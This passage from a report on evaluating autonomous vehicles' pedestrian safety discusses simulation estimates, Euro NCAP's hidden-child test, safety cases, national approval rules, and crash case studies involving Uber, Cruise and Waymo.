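The choice of simulated pedestrian can change the estimate considerably. CARLA's default walker had about three times as many collisions as the human-like pedestrian of Wang, Ebel and colleagues. The human-like pedestrian had more collisions in denser traffic, so an error in the simulated traffic density would cause an error in the estimate.

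One remedy is to adjust the simulation to match crash statistics. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) acknowledges that even realistic simulated traffic may produce dangerous events at the wrong rate. It uses studies of crash causes to work out how much each human error contributes to each type of crash, and assumes that the rate of crashes from an error is proportional to how often the error occurs. If drivers looked away twice as often, for example, crashes from that cause would double. The paper calls this assumption simplifying but necessary. It could fail for pedestrians, since a driver who looks away and a child who steps out late are much more dangerous together than separately.

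The simulator must also reproduce the policy's failures. *TeraSim* (2025) estimates 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles for the planning software of Autoware, an open-source driving system, from about 6,000 simulated episodes. The software received the correct position of every road user, so the estimate excludes crashes caused by failing to detect a pedestrian. The estimate also covers all types of crash, not only those involving pedestrians.

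The paper calls this rate about 2,000 times higher than a human driver's, but the comparison depends on which crashes are counted. Its human rate of 1.86 crashes per million miles is close to the rate of reported crashes in Kalra and Paddock's report, whereas a simulator can record every contact. The crash rate of Autoware's planner would be about 70 times higher than the SHRP 2 rate of one crash per 17,000 miles, which includes minor crashes.

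Any change to the policy also makes the old estimate unreliable, so engineers need a new one for each release. The weights depend on the scenarios and not on the policy, so they remain correct and engineers can reuse the same q. But if the new version fails in different scenarios, an estimate that reuses q may be much less precise or miss the new failures. Repeating the estimate is feasible in simulation, whereas a company can't drive another 1.48 billion miles after every update.

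*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes decades of experience with similar methods in aviation, where engineers use importance sampling to estimate the probability of near mid-air collisions. It cautions that these estimates don't guarantee how a system will perform, because they don't cover every scenario.

Testers can at least show how much their assumptions matter. In the van example, they might assume that a pedestrian steps out late in anywhere from one in 200,000 to one in 50,000 passes, and that 40% to 70% of these cases end in a collision, to allow for errors in the simulated images. The collision rate then ranges from 2 to 14 in a million passes. If a company reports only "5 in a million, with an error of 5.5%", the people who have to approve the release won't see this sevenfold range.

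## Track tests, safety cases and approval rules

Part of the sevenfold range in the van example comes from doubts about the simulator, which engineers can reduce by driving the real car towards a dummy on a closed track. Nobody can stage enough runs to measure a rate of 5 collisions in a million passes, but a few dozen can show whether the car brakes as early and as hard as the simulator predicts. The company then combines the track results with simulation and road data in a safety case, which an authority has to accept before release in some countries.

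### Euro NCAP's hidden child

The best-known physical version of the van scene comes from Euro NCAP, whose tests inspired NeuroNCAP. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) covers automatic emergency braking in cars with a human driver. In the hidden-child test, a moving platform carries a jointed child dummy across the road at 5 km/h. The protocol describes the child as running, but this is a walking pace. Two dark parked vehicles hide the dummy at first. A small family car stands next to the dummy's path, and a small SUV stands behind the car.

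The tested car approaches at 10 to 60 km/h, in steps of 10, by day and by night. Robots keep the car within five centimetres of its intended path and at most 1 km/h above the set speed until it reacts. The laboratory times the dummy to meet the car a quarter, half or three quarters of the way across its front if the car doesn't brake.

Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) specifies that the dummy starts four metres from the point of impact and passes one metre in front of the nearer parked vehicle. The parked vehicles stand one metre to the side of the tested car. If that car is 1.8 metres wide, the dummy emerges from behind them about 1.4 seconds before impact. At 30 km/h the car is then about 11 metres away, much as in the original van scene. A car that takes 0.3 seconds to start braking must brake at 3.9 m/s² to stop in time from 30 km/h and at 7.8 m/s² from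 60 km/h, so the fastest runs leave almost no room for a slow response.

Points depend on the speed at which the car hits the dummy. The table shows the speed bands for a 60 km/h run and the risk of serious injury at the top of each band. The risks come from the interpolated American curve for cars, which is only a rough guide at low speeds and for children.

| Impact speed | Share of points | Risk of serious injury |
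|---|---|---|
| No contact | 100% | 0% |
| Up to 10 km/h | 75% | 3% |
| 10 to 20 km/h | 50% | 7% |
| 20 to 30 km/h | 25% | 13% |
| Above 30 km/h | 0% | up to 59% |

Braking from 60 to 30 km/h removes more than three quarters of the injury risk but earns only a quarter of the points on Euro NCAP's scale. The scale therefore rewards avoiding contact much more than slowing down. That is reasonable when the pedestrian is a child, but Euro NCAP applies the same scoring bands to rear-end collisions between cars, where the same impact speed does far less harm.

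The difference in severity can affect the score only through the number of points for each test, and the pedestrian tests carry few points. According to *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*, frontal collisions account for 60 of the 100 points for crash avoidance. All the pedestrian tests together are worth 10 of these. The hidden-child scenario is worth 2.5, compared with 7.5 for a car crossing another car's path at a junction.

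### Who checks the maker's claims

Euro NCAP tests only a sample of the combinations. The maker first predicts a band for each one, either from simulation or without supporting data. For the hidden child, Euro NCAP then randomly picks five daytime and five night-time combinations from those in which the maker predicts points, and the laboratory runs them. Each set of five has three combinations from the standard range and two from an extended range of harder cases.

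If one of the three standard runs falls short, the maker loses a third of the points for that range. If two fall short, a maker that offered no simulation loses all of them. The penalties are useful, but three runs can easily miss a false claim. If a maker overstated its car's performance in a fifth of the combinations, three randomly chosen runs would all match its predictions about half the time.

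Euro NCAP also makes the standard runs less predictable by adding one variation. The dummy might move 3 km/h faster, start a metre closer or cross at an angle. At Euro NCAP's request, the laboratory can also change the setup with parked vehicles, for example by swapping their order or having the child dummy walk out between them.

Makers submit data from real driving to cover clothing, rain and low sun, and the laboratory does not test these conditions on the track. A policy that overlooks children in dark coats could therefore pass every track run. The maker would gain little by fixing such a fault, since each of the ten variations in the hidden-child test is worth 0.025 points.

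### Why Waymo had to change the test

A driverless car chooses its own speed and path, so a laboratory can't simply hold it at 40 km/h. *Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems*, by Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues, describes what happened when Waymo tried an earlier version of the hidden-child test on its own cars.

The test did not produce the intended emergency because the car slowed down before the dummy reappeared from behind the parked vehicles. The dummy needs a run-up to reach its speed, so Waymo's sensors could detect it before it went behind the vehicles, and the car tracked it. The car also slowed because it could not determine whether the parked vehicles were in an active lane, and at some locations because its map showed a junction ahead.

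Waymo's engineers therefore deleted the side road and its stop sign from the map and covered the signs on the track. They parked two more vehicles beside the original ones and put objects underneath to block the sensors' view. With these changes, the car avoided the dummy at all five speeds tested, between 10 and 60 km/h. Waymo ran the tests itself, and its table of results lists only a pass for each set of speeds, so readers can't tell how close the car came to the dummy.

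Schnelle and colleagues conclude that regulators and rating bodies can't apply driver-assistance protocols unchanged to a driverless system. Speed and visibility pose problems, and a company could also influence the result through the map it makes of the track. The details that might affect the car form far too many combinations to stage. A remote software update can also make a test result out of date.

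These reasons support adapting the test more than dropping it. Some of the difficulties come from Waymo's own sensors and maps. A camera-based policy without a detailed map might not detect the dummy early or know about the junction, so the original test could work as intended. The paper recommends a programme of simulation and road driving like Waymo's own. Such a programme covers many more situations, but its results are harder for outsiders to check than whether a car hit a dummy.

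The changes also removed the caution that would protect a real child. A laboratory could run the test twice, once unchanged and once with all advance cues hidden. The unchanged run would show whether the car slows down early, and the altered run would show how it responds without warning. If the laboratory reports only the altered run, a cautious car and a careless one with equally fast brakes get the same result.

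Waymo also calculated the worst injury each scenario could cause if the tested car did nothing to avoid a collision. The potential for severe injury was low in all the tests between cars, mainly because the equipment can't stage violent crashes. It was higher in the tests with cyclists. Track tests are therefore better suited to severe collisions with people outside a car than to those between cars.

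### A generated scenario on a real road

Track trials can also check whether a danger found in simulation exists in reality. Liu, Guo and colleagues published one such trial in *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (August 2025). In their method, a language model writes a scenario around one dangerous road user, using traffic regulations, driving-test questions and 14 common types of crash. A second program then moves nearby vehicles to leave the tested car less room and block its view of the danger.

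On a closed road, the researchers rebuilt a layout similar to one of these scenarios, in which a pedestrian suddenly emerges from behind an obstruction. An automated vehicle travelling at limited speed failed to react in time in 11 of 15 runs. In a second scenario, which involved a left turn and an accelerating scooter, it failed to change its path in 9 of 15 runs.

This is much weaker than the definitive evidence the researchers claim to have that their scenarios identify physical risks. With 15 runs, the true failure rate could be between about 45% and 92%. The researchers concealed the vehicle's identity for commercial reasons, so nobody else can repeat the trial with the same model. They also don't report the vehicle's speed, how far away the pedestrian appeared or what counted as a timely reaction, so readers can't judge whether a competent driver would have done better.

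The trial suggests that a late response to a hidden pedestrian isn't just a product of simulated images. It can't show that the generator found a weakness that ordinary tests would miss, because the researchers didn't run a standard hidden-pedestrian test on the same vehicle. Running both tests on one vehicle, at the same speed and viewing distance, would show whether the standard test misses the weakness.

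### How a safety case combines the evidence

In a safety case, a company states a claim, divides it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, lists the topics the argument should cover and calls for independent assessment. It does not set a maximum rate of pedestrian collisions. The table shows what part of a safety case for the van scene might look like.

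| Claim | Evidence | What would weaken the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A child steps out late once in 100,000 passes | Recordings from the fleet | More children in a new district |
| The policy rarely hits the child | Closed-loop simulation | Unrealistic images or pedestrians |
| The real car brakes as the simulated one does | Track runs with a dummy | Shorter gaps on the track |
| The remaining collisions cause few serious injuries | Impact speeds and an injury risk curve | A taller vehicle |

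These claims depend on one another. Suppose the simulator predicts that the car will stop 1.5 metres from the dummy, but on the track it travels 0.8 metres further before stopping. Even though the car passed, the engineers have to find out why the distances differ. Until they do, they have to treat every simulated run with a gap below 0.8 metres as a possible collision. If 200 of the 3,927 runs in the earlier grid had such gaps, the result would change from no collisions to up to 200.

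Waymo's Collision Avoidance Testing provides published release criteria for one part of a safety case. The criteria account for the severity of pedestrian collisions through injury thresholds, which are stricter for children than for adults.

Waymo chose those thresholds, built the reference driver and judged the results. An outside assessor would need to examine these choices as well as the final score, because a pass would not show whether the reference driver reacts too slowly or whether Waymo left out a common kind of pedestrian conflict.

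### The UN framework

*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reported that a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. The vote did not put the rules into force, and the official notice from the United Nations (2026) still describes UN Regulation No. 185 as a draft. It becomes law for the participating countries unless more than a fifth of them object within six months of 30 July 2026, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027. A country that objects, or gives notice that it will not yet apply the regulation, will not be bound by it when it takes effect.

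According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must use a safety case to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. The UNECE forum also approved a parallel Global Technical Regulation, which countries outside the agreement behind these rules can write into their own law. *ADS* (2026), a page on the vehicle-regulation website GlobalAutoRegs, lists its requirements as simulation, track tests, road tests, and monitoring after release. The January 2026 draft required systems to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

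The UN rules do not seem to include a fixed pedestrian test like Euro NCAP's. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the group that drafted them told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring. This lets an authority ask for tests that suit a particular car, but two authorities could accept very different evidence about how a car responds to hidden children.

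Officials are still working out how to apply the rules. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a guidance document submitted for the forum's November 2026 session covers how to structure safety cases and choose test environments. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a December 2026 working group agenda that includes end-to-end systems and ways to assess a competent and careful driver, two of the most important topics for learned driving policies.

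### The European Union

Since 2022, an EU regulation has allowed fully automated vehicles in small series, with at most 1,500 registrations per vehicle type each year. It directs makers to consider data from competent and careful human driving when they set their safety targets. It also gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, although makers can justify another measure. At 25 mph, this is 4 deaths per billion miles, compared with about 11 for American traffic as a whole. The limit covers all deaths, so a company could meet it without showing how many of those killed would be pedestrians.

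The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds tests for automated valet parking, as a step towards lifting the limit on registrations for that use. The car must stop for a small object in up to eight kinds of position, such as behind a bend or at the top of a ramp. It must also avoid moving objects that cross its path, with and without something blocking the view. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can demand more scenarios. The authority or a technical service then assesses the system.

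The maker specifies the small object, which is defined as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. A maker whose system fails to detect toddlers could therefore name a larger child, and the basic tests would never include a toddler. An authority could prevent this by setting the minimum size itself.

The parking rules are stricter about collisions. The car may drive at up to 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with someone who crosses its path, which no car can do at every speed. If a child steps out two metres ahead, a car that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² can stop in time only from about 13 km/h or less. To comply, a maker would have to make the car slow down wherever a child could be hidden. A comparison that starts at the policy's own speed can miss this kind of caution.

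### Britain, the United States and China

The table compares the main approaches. The entries for Britain, the United States and China describe the rules at the end of 2025.

| Rules | Legal position | Pedestrian scenarios | Who judges safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Draft, in force from the end of January 2027 at the earliest | Apparently no fixed list | Approval authority, using the maker's safety case |
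| EU | In force, with a limit on registrations | Objects on the path and crossing it, in the parking rules | Approval authority or technical service |
| Britain | Act passed in 2024, full scheme not yet running | None in the Act | Government |
| United States, federal | No approval before sale | None for automated driving as a whole | The maker |
| California | Permits for testing and deployment | No fixed list | The maker certifies, the state reviews |
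| China | Pilot approvals for particular models | Included in a recommended track-test standard | Government, with outside test bodies |

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government has to turn this aim into more detailed principles before it can authorise vehicles under the full scheme. How well the Act protects pedestrians will depend on those principles, because a driving policy could match careful drivers on average and still be less safe near children.

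In the United States, makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which set no human benchmark for automated driving. A federal braking rule issued in 2024 includes tests with pedestrian dummies, including one with a child dummy behind parked cars, but makers have until September 2029 to comply. The rule covers emergency braking, not how a driverless car approaches a street full of children. The federal regulator can act after vehicles are released, as it did in the school-bus recalls.

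California also requires a company to get a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles before it deploys driverless cars. The company has to certify that its own tests show the vehicles are safe. The department reviews the application and can suspend a permit, but it doesn't test each car with a pedestrian dummy. The permit rules require the car to obey traffic law but don't specify a reference driver to compare it with.

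China approved its first two car models for conditional automated driving in December 2025, on specified roads and with a driver ready to take over. Outside test bodies take part in the country's pilot programme, which gives the authorities more direct evidence than a manufacturer's declaration. However, an approval for a few named roads can't show how a driving policy would behave around pedestrians across a city.

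### Published, hidden and generated tests

Authorities that want a pedestrian test can publish the exact scenarios in advance, keep them secret or generate new ones for each car. With published tests, engineers know what their cars must achieve, buyers can compare cars directly, and makers can repeat a test if they dispute the result. But Schnelle and colleagues point out that rating bodies choose tests that some cars pass and others fail, which is useful for comparing cars but doesn't make the tests representative of real crashes.

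The greater danger is training to the test. Euro NCAP's hidden-child test has six speeds, three impact positions and two lighting conditions, which makes 36 combinations. Using the standard layout and its three published variations raises the total to 144. At 20 seconds per run, one computer could simulate them all in 48 minutes. A company could train a learned policy on all 144, and Euro NCAP's random selection would then no longer help.

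The policy might then learn to brake for the dummy's shape, or for a dark family car parked in front of a dark SUV. Luo and colleagues saw something similar in their experiments, where retrained versions of AutoVLA slowed more often for the parked vehicle but responded less often to the dummy.

Secret scenarios make such shortcuts harder to learn, but a maker can't easily challenge a test it hasn't seen, and a car that records its own test reveals the scenario. Generated scenarios can be new each time, but some may make a collision unavoidable, and a search aimed at one policy may treat it unfairly compared with its competitors. The authority would have to run a reference driver through the same scenario before counting a failure.

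A reasonable compromise would be for the authority to publish the ranges and the scoring rule but draw the exact values on the day of the test. For example, it could draw 30 runs from the grid of 3,927 and mix in runs with the same parked vehicles but no child. If the car completed all 30 without a collision, the authority could conclude with 95% confidence that it fails in less than about 10% of the grid. This is far from proving that the car is safe on the road, but it would catch a policy that had learned only the published examples. The runs without a child would expose a policy that brakes for every parked van.

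The authority would also have to repeat the test after updates. A Dutch proposal from October 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would instead regulate AI in vehicles through the maker's internal processes, without product-specific AI tests or a new approval for each updated model. This would let companies correct faults sooner. But an update can also make a policy worse. Open-loop retraining, for example, doubled the rate at which AutoVLA hit pedestrians in closed loop. A few dozen random runs would almost certainly have caught this increase, which an audit of the training process might have missed.

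## What crashes on public roads reveal about the tests

Crashes on public roads show which failures a company's tests missed. The best-documented cases involve Uber, Cruise and Waymo, none of which is known to have been running an end-to-end model. Uber's car used separate programs to detect, predict and plan. Cruise combined trained networks with a collision response designed by engineers. Federal documents don't specify how much of Waymo's planning was learned, but they describe some of the behaviour at fault as deliberately designed. The cases are therefore better evidence about testing than about learned driving policies.

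### Elaine Herzberg, Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a human operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed what the software recorded.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classified as | Predicted path |
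|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 72 km/h | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 70 km/h | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
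| 1.2 | 70 km/h | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 65 km/h | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not detect that Herzberg had been moving steadily across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only if it kept classifying the object as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

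The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, so it would have passed a test of detection alone. A counterfactual edit that removed her from the sensor data would have exposed the fault, because the car's plan would have been the same with or without her until 1.5 seconds before impact. The car did slow down slightly before then, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

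Uber's car had enough room to stop. Based on its recorded speeds, it was about 50 metres from the pedestrian when the software first classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact. Uber allowed the software to brake at up to 7 m/s² and to increase the braking by at most 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop.

The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid a collision within its braking limits. Because engineers worried about false alarms, Uber had designed it to delay emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. If the collision was still unavoidable after that second, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. It was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

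Like a fixed collision penalty in training, this rule gave no weight to impact speed. The car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h, where the German formula gives a 22% risk of death. If it had braked at 7 m/s² from 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have hit her at about 28 km/h, with a 1.2% risk of death. With Uber's limit on how quickly braking could increase, the impact speed would still have been about 56 km/h and the risk 13%. Engineers can find both problems by measuring impact speeds in scenarios where the car can't stop in time.

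A standard track test with an adult dummy might have missed the prediction fault, because the software might have classified the dummy as a pedestrian throughout and predicted its crossing correctly. To expose the fault, the test needed a dummy with a bicycle beside it. Crash records would not have pointed engineers to the location either, since they listed no pedestrian deaths or injuries there in ten years. Yet the city counted 66 pedestrians along that stretch in one day, though a nearby concert probably raised the number.

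The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also found that Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks contributed to the crash. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking without fully replacing it.

Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have recognised Herzberg and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). That claim concerns a single scene that the engineers already knew about. To show that they had corrected the general fault, they would also have had to test the software on people with prams, wheelchairs and shopping carts, at different speeds and in different light.

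### The Cruise crash, San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. According to an engineering review that Cruise commissioned, its car was travelling at about 19 mph and had barely slowed when it hit her. The car then stopped, but its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and made the car pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to 7.7 mph, before stopping again.

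A simulated test that ends at first contact can't reveal how the car failed after hitting the pedestrian. Testers could also miss this failure if they excused the collision because a reference driver would have hit her too, and didn't check what the car did next. Tests of learned policies also need to cover what happens after a collision, since the policy that Gerstenecker and colleagues tested often accelerated after hitting something.

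Testers could let each run continue for a minute after the impact, with a dummy under or beside the car, and require the car to stay where it is. They would have to score this separately, because an injury risk curve based on impact speed doesn't include the harm from dragging.

Cruise estimated in its recall report that, without a software change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a safety driver, so the expected number of such collisions was between 0.05 and 0.5. More driving was therefore a poor way to find the fault. A staged test of how the car behaved after a simulated impact could have found it in a day.

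California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. Cruise's first reports to the authorities had left out the dragging, so regulators have a reason to obtain a car's recordings themselves.

### The child in Santa Monica, 2026

The Santa Monica crash closely resembles the van scene. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car had just turned into a side street after dropping off a passenger at a primary school. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and ran across the road between her car and the large SUV in front of it. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph and braked, but it hit her near its front-right headlight. She reported minor injuries.

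The NTSB gives no impact speed. In a statement quoted in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026), Waymo said its software detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

If the modelled human brakes as hard as the software did, the difference between 6 and 14 mph comes entirely from Waymo's software starting to brake about 0.3 seconds earlier. At a constant 7 m/s², slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.6 metres and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.3 metres. A car at 17 mph covers the 2.3-metre difference in 0.3 seconds. The claimed advantage is plausible, but outsiders would need the recordings and the model's settings to check it.

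A slightly lower approach speed would have mattered just as much. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over a given distance, whatever its starting speed. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces the square by 17² − 6² = 253, so the same braking over the same distance can stop a car from √253, or 15.9 mph. By Waymo's figures, a car travelling at 15 mph would have stopped just before reaching the child. This assumes she would have appeared at the same distance from the car, and the speeds are approximate.

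The crash happened where the speed limit was 25 mph, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15-mph school zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car had probably been speeding inside that zone. This doesn't follow from the published facts, because the car had recently turned from a stop sign and may still have been accelerating. If it left the zone at exactly 15 mph, a very gentle acceleration of about 0.7 m/s² would have brought it to 17 mph before it had to brake. The NTSB would have to publish the car's speed inside the zone to settle the matter.

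*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) sets out an investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of vehicle safety. The agency is looking beyond the car's emergency response to whether it exercised "appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, with children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Waymo's comparison with an attentive human can't show this because the modelled driver starts at the speed the software had chosen, a problem raised by critics of reference models.

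The software would probably have passed Waymo's emergency test on this crash, since the modelled driver also hits the child. Even from 15 mph, a driver who braked 0.3 seconds later than the software did would have hit her. Testers would have classified the crash as avoidable only if they had set the careful speed at roughly 12 mph or less for a street full of parents dropping off children.

The design of such a test also depends on where the child came from. NHTSA's opening document describes a double-parked SUV, while the NTSB's later account, based on video, describes a queue at a stop sign. A policy could learn to slow down beside parked vehicles and still drive past a queue at full speed, even though children are quite likely to get out of waiting cars near a school.

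The car behaved better after the impact than Cruise's had. It stopped almost immediately, and a remote Waymo employee called emergency services before directing it to the kerb. NHTSA is examining this response too. The NTSB's investigation was still open in September 2026, and neither agency appears to have published a conclusion since.

### School buses and the December 2025 recall

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after media reports of a Waymo passing a stopped bus in Atlanta (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). According to a later letter from NHTSA, the car had come out of a side street, driven across the front of the bus close to children who were getting off, and turned left around it.

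Waymo had found a similar case itself. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus on 22 September and then drove on before the bus retracted its stop arm. The recall covers software from the release of 20 August 2025 until the release of 5 November.

The cause was a conflict between the goals of stopping for school buses and staying out of their way. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes Waymo's explanation that engineers had designed the software not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. The software could therefore treat a car that was correctly waiting for a school bus as an obstruction and drive it past the bus.

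A short simulated test could easily miss this fault. If the run ends after 20 seconds with the car still waiting, it counts as a pass, even though the car might have driven on ten seconds later. Testers would have to vary how long the bus stays and where the car stops, and continue each run until the bus has moved off. Counting collisions would not have helped, because Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the fault. The test has to count violations, because a child could be in front of the car the next time one occurs.

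Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, as saying that the update had raised performance "to a level better than human drivers". By then, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations since the start of the school year. Blad reports that the number had reached 23 by late January.

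One of the later violations shows why testing the software alone isn't enough. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a Waymo stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January 2026 and prompted a remote employee to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The employee wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. A simulation that always supplies the correct answer would have missed this failure. Engineers should also test what the car does after a wrong answer and measure how often employees give one.

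Five human drivers passed the same bus illegally, so a policy could be better than the average driver around school buses and still pass some illegally. Comparison with human drivers is therefore a weak standard here.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the company's fix for school bus safety violations was adequate and what caused the later violations. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March.

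The fix may have reduced the rate of violations even though most of them came after it. The update was completed 89 days after the faulty release, and another 354 days passed before the query. At a constant rate, about 80% of the violations would have fallen in the second period, or about three quarters if we leave out an 11-week summer break. A smaller majority could therefore mean that the rate had dropped. Outsiders can't calculate this because NHTSA keeps the total number confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out. The calculation would also have to account for the size of the fleet and the number of buses it met.

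Even a large drop in violations would mean that the fix was incomplete, and Waymo had expressed its confidence early. Peña said in January that its cars met thousands of school buses a week. If the number was 3,000 and the old software had illegally passed one bus in 1,000, then by the rule of three Waymo would need 30,000 encounters without a violation to show that the new rate was below one in 10,000. That would take ten weeks of driving, and Peña spoke about three weeks after the update. Simulation could supply the missing encounters if it included the situations in which the new software still failed.

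Waymo's freeway driving has followed a similar course. The company restricted it because of problems at construction zones, decided on a recall on 8 June 2026, began updating its cars on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June, according to a second Waymo recall report. In November, California ordered its cars off the state's freeways after further encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Whether the same fault was responsible has not been established. Still, both cases suggest that a regulator should ask for the test results behind a fix, including results on scenarios that the old software failed and on new ones that the engineers had not seen when they wrote the fix.

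### Pedestrian injury rates of driverless fleets

These failures occurred in a fleet with a low reported crash rate. Waymo says that in the cities where it operates, its cars have had 92% fewer crashes with pedestrian injuries than human drivers, and 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries to anyone. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports these figures and says analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the broader claim that the cars are safer than human drivers.

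NPR gives the percentages without confidence intervals, whose width depends mainly on the number of crashes. As an invented example, if human drivers would have had 50 pedestrian injury crashes over the same distance and Waymo's cars had 4, the reduction would be 92%. The 95% confidence interval would be about 80% to 98%, assuming the human rate is known exactly.

The human rate is the most debatable part of the comparison. Police records miss many minor injuries, while a driverless car records every contact, so researchers have to estimate how many human crashes went unreported. They also have to match the human driving to the streets and times of day that the driverless cars drive. Waymo chose the comparison and has a commercial interest in the result. But the estimated human rate would have to be about twelve times too high to explain a 92% reduction, and ordinary matching errors are unlikely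 to be that large.

A stronger objection is that the figure combines injuries of every grade and many software releases. It counts the child in Santa Monica, who walked to the kerb, the same as someone who dies. The software with the school-bus fault was in use for about three months, or about 25 million miles at the 2 million miles a week that NPR reports for the fleet. Human drivers kill an average of about 0.05 pedestrians over that distance, so deaths are too rare to show whether a single release is safer or more dangerous than a human driver.

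Later reports of serious crashes raise a further question about what to count. On 26 July 2026, a woman was critically injured in Los Angeles in a crash involving two cars and a pedestrian. Waymo says another car hit a pedestrian pushing a cart, then swerved into the opposite lane and hit the Waymo (ABC7 San Francisco, *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California*, 2026). In Dallas in August, police say, a car hit a man, apparently on foot, who then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane and died (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026).

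Neither report describes a Waymo as the first car to hit a pedestrian. But the Dallas crash began much as the Cruise crash did, so investigators should also look at how the Waymo behaved before and after contact. A company that counts only the crashes its cars cause would leave out both the Dallas death and the Cruise crash.

### What a low crash rate says about the rarest cases

A 92% reduction is good evidence that the cars handle common encounters well, such as people stepping off the kerb in plain view, but much weaker evidence that they handle rare ones well. In this invented example, the fleet's total is 92% lower than that of human drivers, but it has three times as many injury crashes as they do in rare situations.

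| Pedestrian injury crashes over the same distance | Human drivers | Driverless fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Common situations | 98 | 2 |
| Rare situations | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 8 |

If the rare crashes happen at higher speeds, or continue after the first impact as Cruise's did, the reduction in deaths could be much smaller than the reduction in injuries. Separate rates for children, darkness and hidden pedestrians would eventually show a difference this large, but each rate would be based on only a few crashes.

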